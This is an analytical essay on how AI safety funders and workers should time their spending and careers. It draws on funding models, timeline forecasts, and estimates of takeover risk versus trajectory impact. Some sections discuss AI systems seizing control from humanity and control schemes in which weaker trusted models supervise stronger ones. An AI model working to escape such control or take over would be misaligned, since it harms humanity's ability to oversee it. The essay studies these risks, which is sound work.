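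In a second model, the funder has a stock of skills, people and trust that grows by itself. The funder can use it up on direct work, which soon loses its value. The best rate is only 5 to 10 percent a year if the median arrival date is 2030, and about 3 percent at most for the later medians. Direct work peaks after the most likely arrival date, because capacity is still growing faster than the chance of arrival is falling. One reader wondered whether this odd result counted against the model. The arrival distribution gives almost no probability to the first few years, and Cook and Corlouer accept that a higher probability of early arrival would raise early spending.

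In the model, U rises by 36 percent if the funder learns the arrival date six months ahead and spends 10 percent of the money in that time. It rises by 56 percent if the funder has a year's notice and spends 20 percent of the money.

These two gains are unreliable. Trammell noticed that the value of spending after the warning, relative to spending before it, depends on the unit of money. For research, the model raises spending to the power of 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it. Counting in dollars instead of millions of dollars therefore multiplies early research by 63 and late research by 2, even though actual spending is the same. Cook replied that the main results assume no warning, so the table above does not have this problem.

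### Betting on the less likely timeline

A funder who expects AGI soon might still save money in case it arrives late, on the grounds that nothing useful could be done in time if it arrived early. This applies Delaney's "playing to your outs" to money, and Cook and Corlouer found that it is only occasionally worthwhile. The chance of success has to start low and rise steeply once the funder reaches a level of preparedness achievable within a few decades. The discount rate also has to be low, and influence must either stay affordable or not matter much. Their example has a median AGI arrival date of 2030, an initial chance of success of 0.1 percent, a discount rate of 0.5 percent, and research that can largely replace influence.

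Even a funder whose median forecast for advanced AI is 2050 should spend quickly now if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either fades fast or will soon become expensive. Influence could become expensive if governments and large corporations began competing to shape what AI developers do.

Cook later estimated how much a better forecast would be worth to a funder weighing a short-timeline view, with a median of 2027, against a medium one, with a median of 2039. If a funder who is nearly certain of the medium view becomes convinced of the short one and changes the spending schedule to match, U rises by about 40 percent. The reverse change raises it by about 20 percent. Changing the probability of either view by less than 10 percentage points adds almost nothing, and even a move from 40 to 60 percent has little effect on the best schedule. Better forecasts therefore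 help most when a funder is confident in the wrong view. If the problem is hard, funders who are wrongly confident in short timelines gain the most, presumably because they would otherwise run out of money too early.

### How far to trust the rates

The model has about 40 parameters for the user to set. Cook supplied the estimates himself and said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". His 90 percent range for the starting money ran from $1 billion to $15 billion.

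In November 2022 Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the parameters from ranges like this one. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was about 8 percent before then and 6 percent afterwards. The simulation used few samples and allowed for a late warning. Cook expected the rates to be higher without a warning, although in the main model a warning had raised them. The 4 to 6 percent range is close to the 4 percent schedule that Cook and Corlouer used as their baseline, and far below 35 percent, which suits only a funder who is sure of both a 2030 median and a hard problem.

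They consider the model's treatment of outside research its biggest weakness. In the model, only the funder's money produces safety research, but universities, governments and AI companies produce it too. If those institutions produce a lot, the funder's schedule hardly matters. This is a bigger problem if timelines are long, because everyone else then has more time to contribute.

Trammell objected to the assumption of a single funder. A donor who controls only part of the budget must consider how other donors will respond, and may do best to wait while they spend. Cook replied that AI safety funders have similar enough goals to be treated as a single funder. This was more plausible when two donors held most of the money.

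The model also assumes that spending cannot affect how soon AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer thought this mattered little because funders had too little power to delay AGI, especially if it was coming soon. Some funders now hope to delay it. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists speed limits and off-switches for AI among the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who started and finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If such measures did delay AGI, it would make sense to spend a larger share of the budget on influence, and saved money would have longer to grow.

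### FTX and the risk in saved money

Cook and Corlouer estimated the wealth of donors in effective altruism at $32.3 billion, including $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They published this estimate on 24 October 2022, and FTX collapsed within weeks.

More than half of the estimated capital was gone. In the model's sensitivity test, halving the starting money reduces U by 31 percent, from 0.317 to 0.219. Choosing the best spending schedule gains less than that in seven of the nine cases in the table.

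The collapse also invalidated the growth estimate. Cook had based his estimate of 20 percent a year on a rise from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. Without Bankman-Fried's money, the 2022 total was $15.3 billion and growth was 6 or 7 percent a year, below even the long-run rate in the model. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate, but in Cook and Corlouer's tests it stayed above the rate at which funders were spending.

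The collapse of Bankman-Fried's fortune shows that saved money can disappear before AI arrives. Because the fortune rested on fraud, its collapse is not a reason to think the movement should have spent the money faster. A 3 percent annual chance of losing the whole fund reduces the value of waiting by about as much as adding 3 percentage points to the annual chance of AGI. Funders can lower the risk of loss by spreading their investments, and charities can lower it by having several funders.

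Much of the new money for AI safety may again depend on one company. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the AI company Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in autumn 2026. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price, though not only to AI safety. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. One advantage of AI company shares is that they will probably be worth most if AI advances quickly and safety money is urgent, but they could also fall sharply before anyone can sell.

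### Funding and spending rates in 2026

Cook and Corlouer estimated in 2022 that AI safety funders were spending at most 3 percent of their capital a year. Spending has risen a great deal since. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

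Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, has compiled figures for the main funders. Its 2025 total for Coefficient Giving is higher because it includes a broader fund for catastrophic risks.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | $60m | $200m |
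| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation (pools money from several donors) | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders together | $32m | $138m |

These figures add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 total is probably too high because some grants are counted twice when funders give to one another, several figures are targets, and Macroscopic's figure covers all its causes. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is an estimate, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants.

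The spending rate also depends on how much capital there is. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Forbes India's *Change agents* put his personal fortune at $11 billion and their foundation's assets at about $10 billion. One billion dollars is 4.8 percent of that total. In 2021 Open Philanthropy spent $80 million on AI risk out of $17.8 billion, or 0.45 percent, so by this measure the rate has grown about tenfold.

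However, Cook and Corlouer divided spending by only the capital meant for AI, which they guessed was at least one sixth of the total. Using one sixth now gives a spending rate of 29 percent, close to what their model recommends if the median AGI date is 2030. This estimate is probably too high, because AI now takes a larger share of the couple's giving and some of the new commitments cover two or three years. If one third of the capital is meant for AI, the rate is 14 percent. So their claim that funders spend too slowly no longer clearly applies to the largest funder, unless AGI is likely by about 2030.

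The expected wave of new donations is another reason to spend early. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions* reports an argument by Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, that a donor's dollars are worth more before such a wave than after it. Under Cook and Corlouer's research equation, if total research spending tripled next year, an extra dollar then would add only 46 percent as much research as an extra dollar now, so a donor would have to more than double the money within a year to make waiting worthwhile. Coefficient Giving adds that organisations need time to hire and plan, which also makes money worth more today than in two years.

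Dickens's model assumes that funders can turn money into research instantly and at any scale, but somebody has to find and check the projects. A member of Coefficient Giving's staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually go unspent for another year. Some AI safety money is therefore saved because there are too few grantmakers, not because funders have decided to wait.

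One reader, who had worked as a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted this. He could name five organisations that could use an extra $10 million well, and the fund's evaluators had distributed millions after a month or two of part-time work. The reply was that some of those organisations wanted other funders, some could not use more money well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and others were waiting for staff to review them. The new staff would also spend much of their time identifying organisations the field lacks and recruiting founders for them, which takes far longer per dollar than answering applications.

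## Estimates for particular timelines and particular decisions

Cotton-Barratt's models compare early and late arrival by how much an extra unit of work would reduce the danger, but they leave out how good the future would be if the danger passed. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor tried to estimate that missing quantity in their January 2026 research note for Forethought.

### Preventing takeover and improving what follows

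MacAskill and Taylor distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to lower the chance of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. They call the benefit of this "takeover impact". The other is to make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. They call the benefit of this "trajectory impact".

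Let P be the chance of avoiding takeover and V the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, on a scale where a future after takeover counts as 0 and the best achievable future as 1. The expected value of the future is then P × V, and

takeover impact = increase in P × V

trajectory impact = increase in V × P

A safety researcher's work is worth more if people would use their survival well, and work to prevent coups is worth more if humans are likely to stay in control.

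MacAskill and Taylor compare three scenarios, in which full automation of AI R&D arrives by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably develops transformative AI. Governments and most industries have barely adopted AI by then, and the safety field has plenty of money but no time to spend most of it. In the 2035 scenario, the United States probably still leads, but China may have overtaken it, and people have had almost a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's. In the 2045 scenario, the two countries are about equally likely to lead.

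They also expect AI to improve more slowly after automation if automation comes later. AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. Software is the fastest route and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early intelligence explosion would come mainly from better software, while a late one would depend more on factories. Also, if improvements in AI are hard to make, automation arrives later and progress after it is slower too. Slower progress gives institutions more warning of each problem and more time to use AI systems that are still under human control.

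### The factors each author multiplied

To estimate V, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best achievable one. To reach such a future, humanity has to get past four obstacles in roughly the next century:

- Extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources.
- Another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers, that kills everyone or leaves civilisation much worse.
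- Leaders with the wrong starting values. Enough of the people with power must hold values that careful reflection would turn into good ones.
- A failure of reflection or aggregation. People might fix their values too early or suppress true ideas, or groups with different values might fail to reach agreements that benefit them all.

Each probability assumes that humanity has avoided takeover and the earlier obstacles, so the probabilities can be multiplied together. The authors set a fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future once humanity is past all four obstacles, to 1 in every scenario because they had no strong opinion on how it varies.

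| Chance of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough starting values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or aggregation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
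| V as stated | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| V recomputed from the factors | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor bases her first row on how likely each country is to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist it. For the three scenarios, she estimates 10, 30 and 50 percent for China and 85, 55 and 35 percent for the United States. She thinks Chinese dominance would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. She puts the risk under American dominance at 22, 10 and 7 percent. In the 2027 scenario, the total risk is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 0.24, most of it from an American coup, which leaves the 76 percent in the table. In the 2045 scenario, it is 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.07 = 0.27, nearly all of it from China. That would leave 73 percent, slightly less than the 75 percent in her table.

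Taylor's result for 2045 contains a larger discrepancy. Her four factors multiply to 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.157, but the figure in the note is 0.14. With the corrected figure, the future is worth 75 percent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, instead of 93 percent more. Her scenarios stay in the same order, with 2035 first, then 2027, then 2045. MacAskill also puts 2035 first, with the other two almost level.

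### How much better early work has to be

Because V is higher in the 2035 scenario, someone who works to prevent takeover should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk by more in that scenario. To break even, the reduction must be larger by the ratio of the two values of V, which is 0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29 on Taylor's estimates and 0.068 / 0.044 = 1.54 on MacAskill's. For example, a researcher who could lower takeover risk by 1 percentage point if automation came in 2035 should focus on 2027 only if they could lower it by more than 1.29 points in that scenario on Taylor's estimates, or 1.54 points on MacAskill's.

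These figures measure leverage alone. If the researcher thinks the 2035 scenario is three times as likely as the 2027 one, the required reductions rise to 3.9 and 4.6 points.

Even so, an advantage of 29 or 54 percent is small compared with some estimates of how much more an early worker can achieve. At Cotton-Barratt's medians, early arrival had 15 times the leverage of late arrival in one model and three times in the other. If success in the later scenario were worth 1.5 times as much, those ratios would fall to ten and two. His scenarios covered much longer periods, so his ratios don't apply exactly here. But they show that the choice between 2027 and 2035 depends mostly on the difference in risk reduction, for which MacAskill and Taylor give only qualitative arguments.

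### Advice for different people

Forethought recommends focusing on the 2027 scenario for people who already know the field well and can start direct work on takeover risk immediately. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that these people could reduce the risk enough to pass the break-even point. Such people would be scarce if automation came that soon, because nobody would have time to train many more.

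The advice for funders is to aim closer to 2035. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively by the end of 2027, but with more time, funders can increase their grants gradually and let new organisations grow. A slower intelligence explosion may also give them a long period in which they can pay for AI researchers that match human ones and remain under human control. Once an AI system can do a job, a funder could employ thousands of copies of it without recruiting or training anyone. Funders can still make grants before the 2030s, since a grant that founds a research organisation in 2027 may do most of its good in 2035.

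According to the note, people who want to improve futures without an AI takeover should tentatively aim at 2045, because the chance of avoiding takeover will be higher by then. The safety field would have had more money and time, and slower progress would make control easier. The most promising methods of control use weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones, and these methods work less well if capabilities jump suddenly. However, today's AI may be unusually safe because developers first train it on human text, which gives it a good understanding of human values. Later AI might learn in some other way.

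MacAskill and Taylor are unsure whether people could raise V by more in the later scenario. People would understand the problems better by then. Researchers have analysed some important threats in depth only in the last few years, including coups that use AI and the gradual loss of human influence without any single takeover. But people in AI safety now have close ties to the leading companies, and those ties would be less useful if governments took over AI development or China moved ahead.

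The higher value of P can outweigh only a limited loss of influence. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 80 percent in the 2027 scenario, it can be at most 1.25 times as high in 2045, and a 20 percent fall in what people can achieve would cancel that advantage. If the chance is 30 percent in 2027 and 75 percent in 2045, it is 2.5 times as high. The case for aiming at 2045 is therefore much stronger for people who think early takeover is likely.

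Taylor's estimates of V are also four or five times MacAskill's, mainly because he is far less confident that leaders will have good-enough values. He gives some weight to the view that only people already sympathetic to a broadly utilitarian outlook would qualify. The difference hardly affects which scenario to aim at, but it affects which kind of work to do. Suppose P is 80 percent in the 2035 scenario. Raising V by one percentage point then adds 0.008 to the expected value of the future, while lowering takeover risk by one point adds 0.0027 on Taylor's estimates and 0.0007 on MacAskill's. Point for point, improving the future is worth about three times as much as preventing takeover on her figures and about 12 times as much on his. The note doesn't estimate how hard it is to gain a point of either.

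### How far the authors trust their numbers

MacAskill and Taylor describe the note as rough and say its simplifying assumptions are too strong. Before doing the calculation, they expected V to be highest on longer timelines, because a world with short timelines looked so chaotic. They changed their minds largely because they had underestimated how much more likely a Chinese lead becomes with time. They add that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. They stand by their claim that people should take V into account.

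Their caution is justified, because the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes mostly from the two rows they can explain least. Taylor calls her numbers for starting values and for reflection "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. If each author had entered the same figures for 2027 and 2035 in those two rows, the advantage of 2035 would fall from 31 to 4 percent for Taylor and from 56 to 6 percent for MacAskill. (The unrounded products give 31 and 56 percent instead of 29 and 54.)

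The results also depend on Taylor's assumption that Chinese dominance is more likely than American dominance to end in extreme concentration of power. Without that assumption, her first row would be about 79, 92 and 94 percent. The 2035 scenario would then be worth 44 percent more than the 2027 one, and the 2045 scenario would be worth 10 percent less instead of 25 percent less. MacAskill mentions an argument even more favourable to China, that a state with tight control over information might better protect people from extremely persuasive but harmful ideas.

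The choice of scenarios also makes the results less useful for a five-year plan. The end of 2027 is now little more than a year away, so almost no new project can help in that scenario. The next estimate is for 2035, four years after the five-year window closes. Someone who expects automation in 2030 has to guess where their case falls between the two.

### Ord's broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord asks how people should plan if they take seriously their uncertainty about all the scenarios, rather than which scenario they should aim at. Well-informed experts disagree a great deal, and many individually give wide ranges. Ord concludes that people should have broad timelines, spread over many years, rather than short or long ones.

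His own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years from now. He chose AI powerful enough to take over the world as his threshold because he thinks most plans need to have paid off by the time such AI arrives. He thinks later results are likely to be seriously disrupted, though he does not say they would be worthless.

Ord warns that a wide range of possible dates does not justify picking a convenient one. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he gives the example of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right. It should also begin earthworks to divert the lava, since there may be time to finish them.

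A long wait would also change which plans make sense. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the American president, the leading companies and the main technology will probably be the same as now. By 2035 the United States will be in the presidential term after next, a stock market crash may have removed some of today's companies, and high unemployment may have made strict AI regulation popular. Ord therefore recommends being more open to ideas that would fail in today's politics and doing less work tailored to current circumstances. He would also be less willing to compromise his values to please whoever is in charge now. He told Wiblin that building a European alternative to American AI is pointless if transformative AI arrives in two years but could be the most important project of all if it takes ten.

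### A book that takes five years

Ord's example of slow work is a book. An author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and then wait another year or more for it to influence people, which takes about five years. Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving in that time. If the book would be worthless in that case, its expected value is 80 percent of what it would be if there were no deadline.

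Ord had once thought there was no time for another book, and he had the same worry before he wrote *The Precipice*, his book about risks to humanity's future. It has since inspired many people to work on those risks. This shows that a book can be worth writing, but it is a poor guide to how much the average book achieves, because Ord chose the example after he knew how it had turned out.

The 80 percent depends entirely on his forecast. If the chance of arrival within five years is 50 percent, the book keeps half its value, and if the chance is 80 percent, it keeps a fifth. To see what this means for a decision, compare the book with work that takes effect immediately and has a benefit of 1. Let F be the chance of arrival within five years, B the book's benefit if it is in time, and k the weight on immediate work if AI does arrive within five years. Immediate work is then worth F × k + (1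 − F), while the book is worth B × (1 − F). The book is better if

B > 1 + k × F / (1 − F)

| Chance of arrival within five years | Share of the book's value left | B needed if k = 1 | B needed if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 20% | 5 | 13 |

The last column allows for neglectedness, which Ord says can matter more than the risk of being late. On his own forecast, a book that would do twice as much good as the alternative is worth writing even if early work counts triple. With a 50% chance of arrival, the book would have to do four times as much good.

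The middle row is close to Ryan Greenblatt's view. *Timelines to what?* reports that he puts the chance of full automation of AI R&D at roughly 25 percent by September 2028 and 50 percent by March 2031. But this automation would probably come before the changes Ord has in mind, so a book published soon after it might still be useful. If a late book keeps a fifth of its value, the three shares in the table rise to 84, 60 and 36 percent.

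By the summer, Ord allowed for shorter timelines than his own. He told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 percent of its expected value, but that this would matter little if the project would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much. A tenfold advantage outweighs the loss in every case in the table except the last, where AI is 80 percent likely to arrive first and early work counts triple. However, a tenfold advantage is hard to recognise five years before the results are in.

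Ord also makes a more general guess about people whose best option, leaving AI timelines aside, would take 5 to 10 years to pay off. He guesses that it would still be their best option about half the time once they took timelines into account. This doesn't mean that half of all safety work should be slow, because the guess doesn't cover people whose best option would pay off sooner.

His own forecast makes the guess reasonable. He gives AI a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years and an even chance within twelve, which puts the chance within ten years at roughly 40 percent. If neglectedness is ignored, a slow option then has to be 1.25 to 1.7 times as good as an immediate one. If early work counts triple, it has to be 1.75 to 3 times as good. Ord says it is not uncommon for someone's best option to be several times better than their second best, and those people could keep their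 original plan. For someone who gives AI an even chance of arriving within five years, the quickest of these projects would have to be at least twice as good as an immediate option, and the rest better still, so the slow option would be the right choice less often.

People may also reject slow projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived first. Ord accepts that an author who spent years on a book would regret it if that happened. But he told Wiblin that the regret would not show that the decision had been wrong, because the author had to decide without knowing the date. He would prefer people to specialise, so that someone prepares for each plausible arrival time and nobody has to prepare for all of them.

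How the field should divide its effort is harder to settle. Ord thinks that governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, and that people who already work on AI risk may do too little for late arrival. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

### When the important decisions happen

Describing Ord's book as either in time or late treats transformative AI as a single deadline. Trevor Levin objects to this in *Timelines to what?*, published on 11 June 2026. He argues that people will make the most important decisions over many years, some before the technical milestones and some after them. Governments and companies have probably made a few already. He proposes that people plan around the distribution of those decisions, weighting each period by how much difference their own work could make in it. He calls this decision importance, adjusted for leverage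 (DIAL).

Levin's example of a two-year master's degree shows what each step changes. The simplest method assumes a single date for transformative AI. If that date is the end of 2033, a policy worker who starts in January 2027 can work for seven years before then, and one who takes the degree first can work for five. The degree makes the second worker 40 percent more effective, and 5 × 1.4 = 7, so the two options are equal. When Levin replaces the single date with a probability distribution, taking the degree comes out barely ahead.

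Next, Levin replaces the arrival dates with Greenblatt's estimates of when the important decisions will be made, which is noticeably later than the technology arrives. Greenblatt gives an even chance of automated AI R&D by March 2031 but places only 40 percent of decision importance before 2033. With these estimates, the degree wins by 63 to 60. Levin calls this win more decisive than the previous one, but the margin is only 5 percent. The result reverses when he applies his threefold weight to work before 2029.

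If k is the weight on work before 2029, the worker who skips the degree scores 15k + 45, and the graduate, who misses the first period, scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. The two scores are equal when 15k = 18, which gives the break-even weight of 1.2.

More generally, a degree is worth taking if

gain in effectiveness × later importance > k × importance missed

The left side is 0.4 × 45 = 18. With no extra weight, the right side is 15, so the result is close. With Levin's weight of three, the right side is 45, and the degree falls far short.

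### How the degree's details change the result

Levin assumes that the degree has no effect after 2036, when the rest of the worker's record will matter more. If the 40 percent gain instead lasted for ever and decisions after 2036 counted in full, the gain would be 0.4 × 85 = 34, and the break-even weight would rise to about 2.3. A weight of three would still favour going straight to work.

A degree's length matters more than its lasting benefit. Suppose a one-year degree gives the same 40 percent gain and the 15 points before 2029 are spread evenly over 2027 and 2028. The student then misses 7.5 points instead of 15 and is more effective in 2028. If early work counts triple, the one-year degree scores 1.4 × (22.5 + 45) = 94.5, and going straight to work scores 90. The two options tie when early work counts four times as much as later work. Someone who accepts all of Levin's weights could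 reject a two-year degree and accept a one-year degree that taught them as much.

Some of the 15 points may also belong to decisions made before the course begins in January 2027. If three of them do, the student misses only 12, and the break-even weight for the two-year degree is 1.5.

Experience at work, however, counts against the degree. Levin assumes that a worker's impact does not change over time, but someone who starts a policy job in 2027 will probably be better at it by 2029. If those two years made the worker 20 percent more effective than a new entrant until 2036, the worker would score 15k + 54. That is higher than the graduate's 63 whenever k is above 0.6, so the degree would lose even if early work got no extra weight (k = 1).

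### Where the weights come from

The importance figures are one person's judgement. Greenblatt endorsed something like them in a conversation, and Levin, who largely defers to him on AI forecasts, adopted them. The threefold and one-third weights have an even weaker basis, an internal 2024 survey at Coefficient Giving that did not ask quite the same question. The arguments for larger ratios seem to Levin about as good as those for smaller ones.

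The survey is also two years old. Funders have since increased their spending on AI safety several times over, which makes work on early scenarios less neglected. But if people now expect even more growth in the 2030s, the ratio between early and late work may have changed little.

*Timelines to what?* also puts more weight on the near term because people can plan for it more precisely. This reason counts against some slow options more than others. Someone with a master's degree can still choose in 2032 what to work on, but researchers preparing for AI in the late 2030s have to guess today what that AI will be like. Levin therefore treats the degree as a fairly flexible investment and would expect long-run research to do worse under his weights.

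Importance and leverage may also overlap. In principle, importance is how much is decided in a period, and leverage is how much one person can affect those decisions. But someone who says that 15 percent of decision importance falls before 2029 may already be thinking of the decisions that people like them could influence. If so, applying the threefold weight double-counts part of that advantage.

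On the other hand, Levin's weights leave out MacAskill and Taylor's point that success may be worth more if AI arrives later. Dividing his early weight by their break-even ratios roughly corrects for this. The weight falls from 3 to 2.3 on Taylor's estimates and to 1.9 on MacAskill's, both still above 1.2. So their estimates give no reason to choose the two-year degree if Levin's other assumptions hold.

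Levin's figures can also replace the single deadline in Ord's example. Suppose a book begun at the end of 2026 has its effect from the end of 2031, and decisions are spread evenly within each four-year period. About 66 percent of decision importance would still be to come when the book takes effect. Levin's leverage weights reduce that share to about 38 percent, compared with the 80 percent of its full worth that the book would keep in Ord's example. With those weights, the book would have to do about 2.6 times as much good as immediate work to be the better choice.

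## Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive

A five-year book project keeps 80 percent of its value under Ord's forecast and about half under Greenblatt's. Most of the difference comes from the probability each assigns to transformative AI arriving within about five years. A planner can look for that probability in any forecast, whatever its median date.

The table lists eight forecasts. In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives his own and quotes three others, from Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the research group Epoch AI; Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. The two Metaculus dates come from the site's list of questions in July 2026, and Greenblatt's estimate is the one Levin reported in June. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the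 cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports the latest forecast, from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. His threshold is superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Threshold | Median | Chance by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | about 2025 | AI can do all remote work | 2045 | below 50% |
| Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the pace of science | 2038 | a little over 20% |
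| Metaculus | July 2026 | "first general AI system" | October 2032 | below 50% |
| Patel | by March 2026 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a human | 2032 | about 50% or less |
| Greenblatt | June 2026 | AI does all AI R&D | March 2031 | above 50% |
| Kokotajlo | by March 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 50–63% |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | above 50% |
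| Shlegeris | November 2026 | superintelligence | none given | at least 33% |

Only Ord gives a figure for almost exactly this period, about a one in five chance within five years of March 2026. The other entries in the last column are inferred from medians or other points on each distribution. Kokotajlo, for example, gives a 28 percent chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and 35 percent during the next, for a total of 63 percent by January 2033. His median is 2030, so his figure for the end of 2031 lies between 50 and 63 percent. Shlegeris gives a one in three chance for the next year alone, so his figure for the whole period must be higher.

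### How much the threshold matters

The two Metaculus questions give the cleanest comparison, because they ran on the same site in the same month. Their medians are about four years apart, one before the end of 2031 and one after. A planner could therefore conclude that "AGI" will probably arrive within the window, or that it probably won't, depending on which question they used.

Different thresholds probably also explain part of the eight-year gap between Kokotajlo's median and Ord's. An AI system could match top experts at nearly every cognitive task some time before anyone used it to double the pace of science. But much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same threshold. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra all forecast when AI could replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs, and their medians differed greatly. Ord observes that the three distributions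 nevertheless overlapped a good deal, because each was so wide.

Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley, but at its edge they disagree about whether they are inside. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that current AI already counts as AGI. Ord sets the bar higher but calls the matter debatable. For planning, the threshold that matters is the point at which a particular project stops being useful. Tests designed for today's AI agents might stop being useful once AI R&D is fully automated, while a book on how to govern AI might remain useful until something closer to Ord's threshold.

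A superintelligent AI could presumably do everything the other definitions require, so anyone who gives it a one in three chance of arriving by late 2027 must give the lower thresholds at least the same chance. Ord's 80 percent interval begins three years out, which means that in March he gave his own, lower threshold only about a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2029. Different definitions therefore can't explain the disagreement between these two forecasts.

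### How forecasts have moved

Over five years, Metaculus forecasters cut their average expected wait for AGI from about 50 years to about 5. In October 2022, their median forecast was still 2040. Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers for the AI Impacts project in 2022 and 2023, asking when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' expected waits also shrank, by about 30 percent in a single year, though individual answers still varied widely.

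A long run of revisions toward earlier dates suggests that forecasters used their evidence poorly. Otherwise, slow progress should have surprised them about as much as fast progress, and their dates should have moved later about as often as earlier. The recent record gives only mixed support for correcting this by moving today's dates earlier still. Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. Between 2023 and March 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution also shifted later, while Erdil's shifted earlier.

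Most of the bold forecasts have not yet reached their target dates. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The following month he added that AI at that level would almost certainly arrive by 2030. About a year remains in the period he considered most likely.

Rodriguez and Naam reach opposite conclusions about whether AI is keeping pace with the scenario in *AI 2027*. When Kokotajlo and his coauthors began the scenario, 2027 was near his median forecast, but by the time they wrote it, they meant it to illustrate an early arrival. In the scenario, AI doubles the pace of AI research in early 2027. Rodriguez compares this with evidence from inside Anthropic and concludes that events may be a few months ahead of the scenario. In *The Most Important Charts in AI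 are Wrong*, Naam compares the length of tasks that AI finishes without help in the scenario with real work inside AI companies, and finds that the scenario overstates it by a factor of more than 100. They could both be right, because AI that mostly assists researchers may speed up a company a great deal while still failing at long tasks on its own.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The largest revisions to forecasts in 2026 came after 5 November, when METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The researchers wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next generation, progress could become self-reinforcing, a process known in the field as recursive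 self-improvement.

Outsiders had found it hard to judge how much AI was speeding up work at AI companies. Anthropic had seemed to say that its Mythos model made staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said there was virtually no public information about the survey behind the figure or what Anthropic meant by it. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos announcement, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

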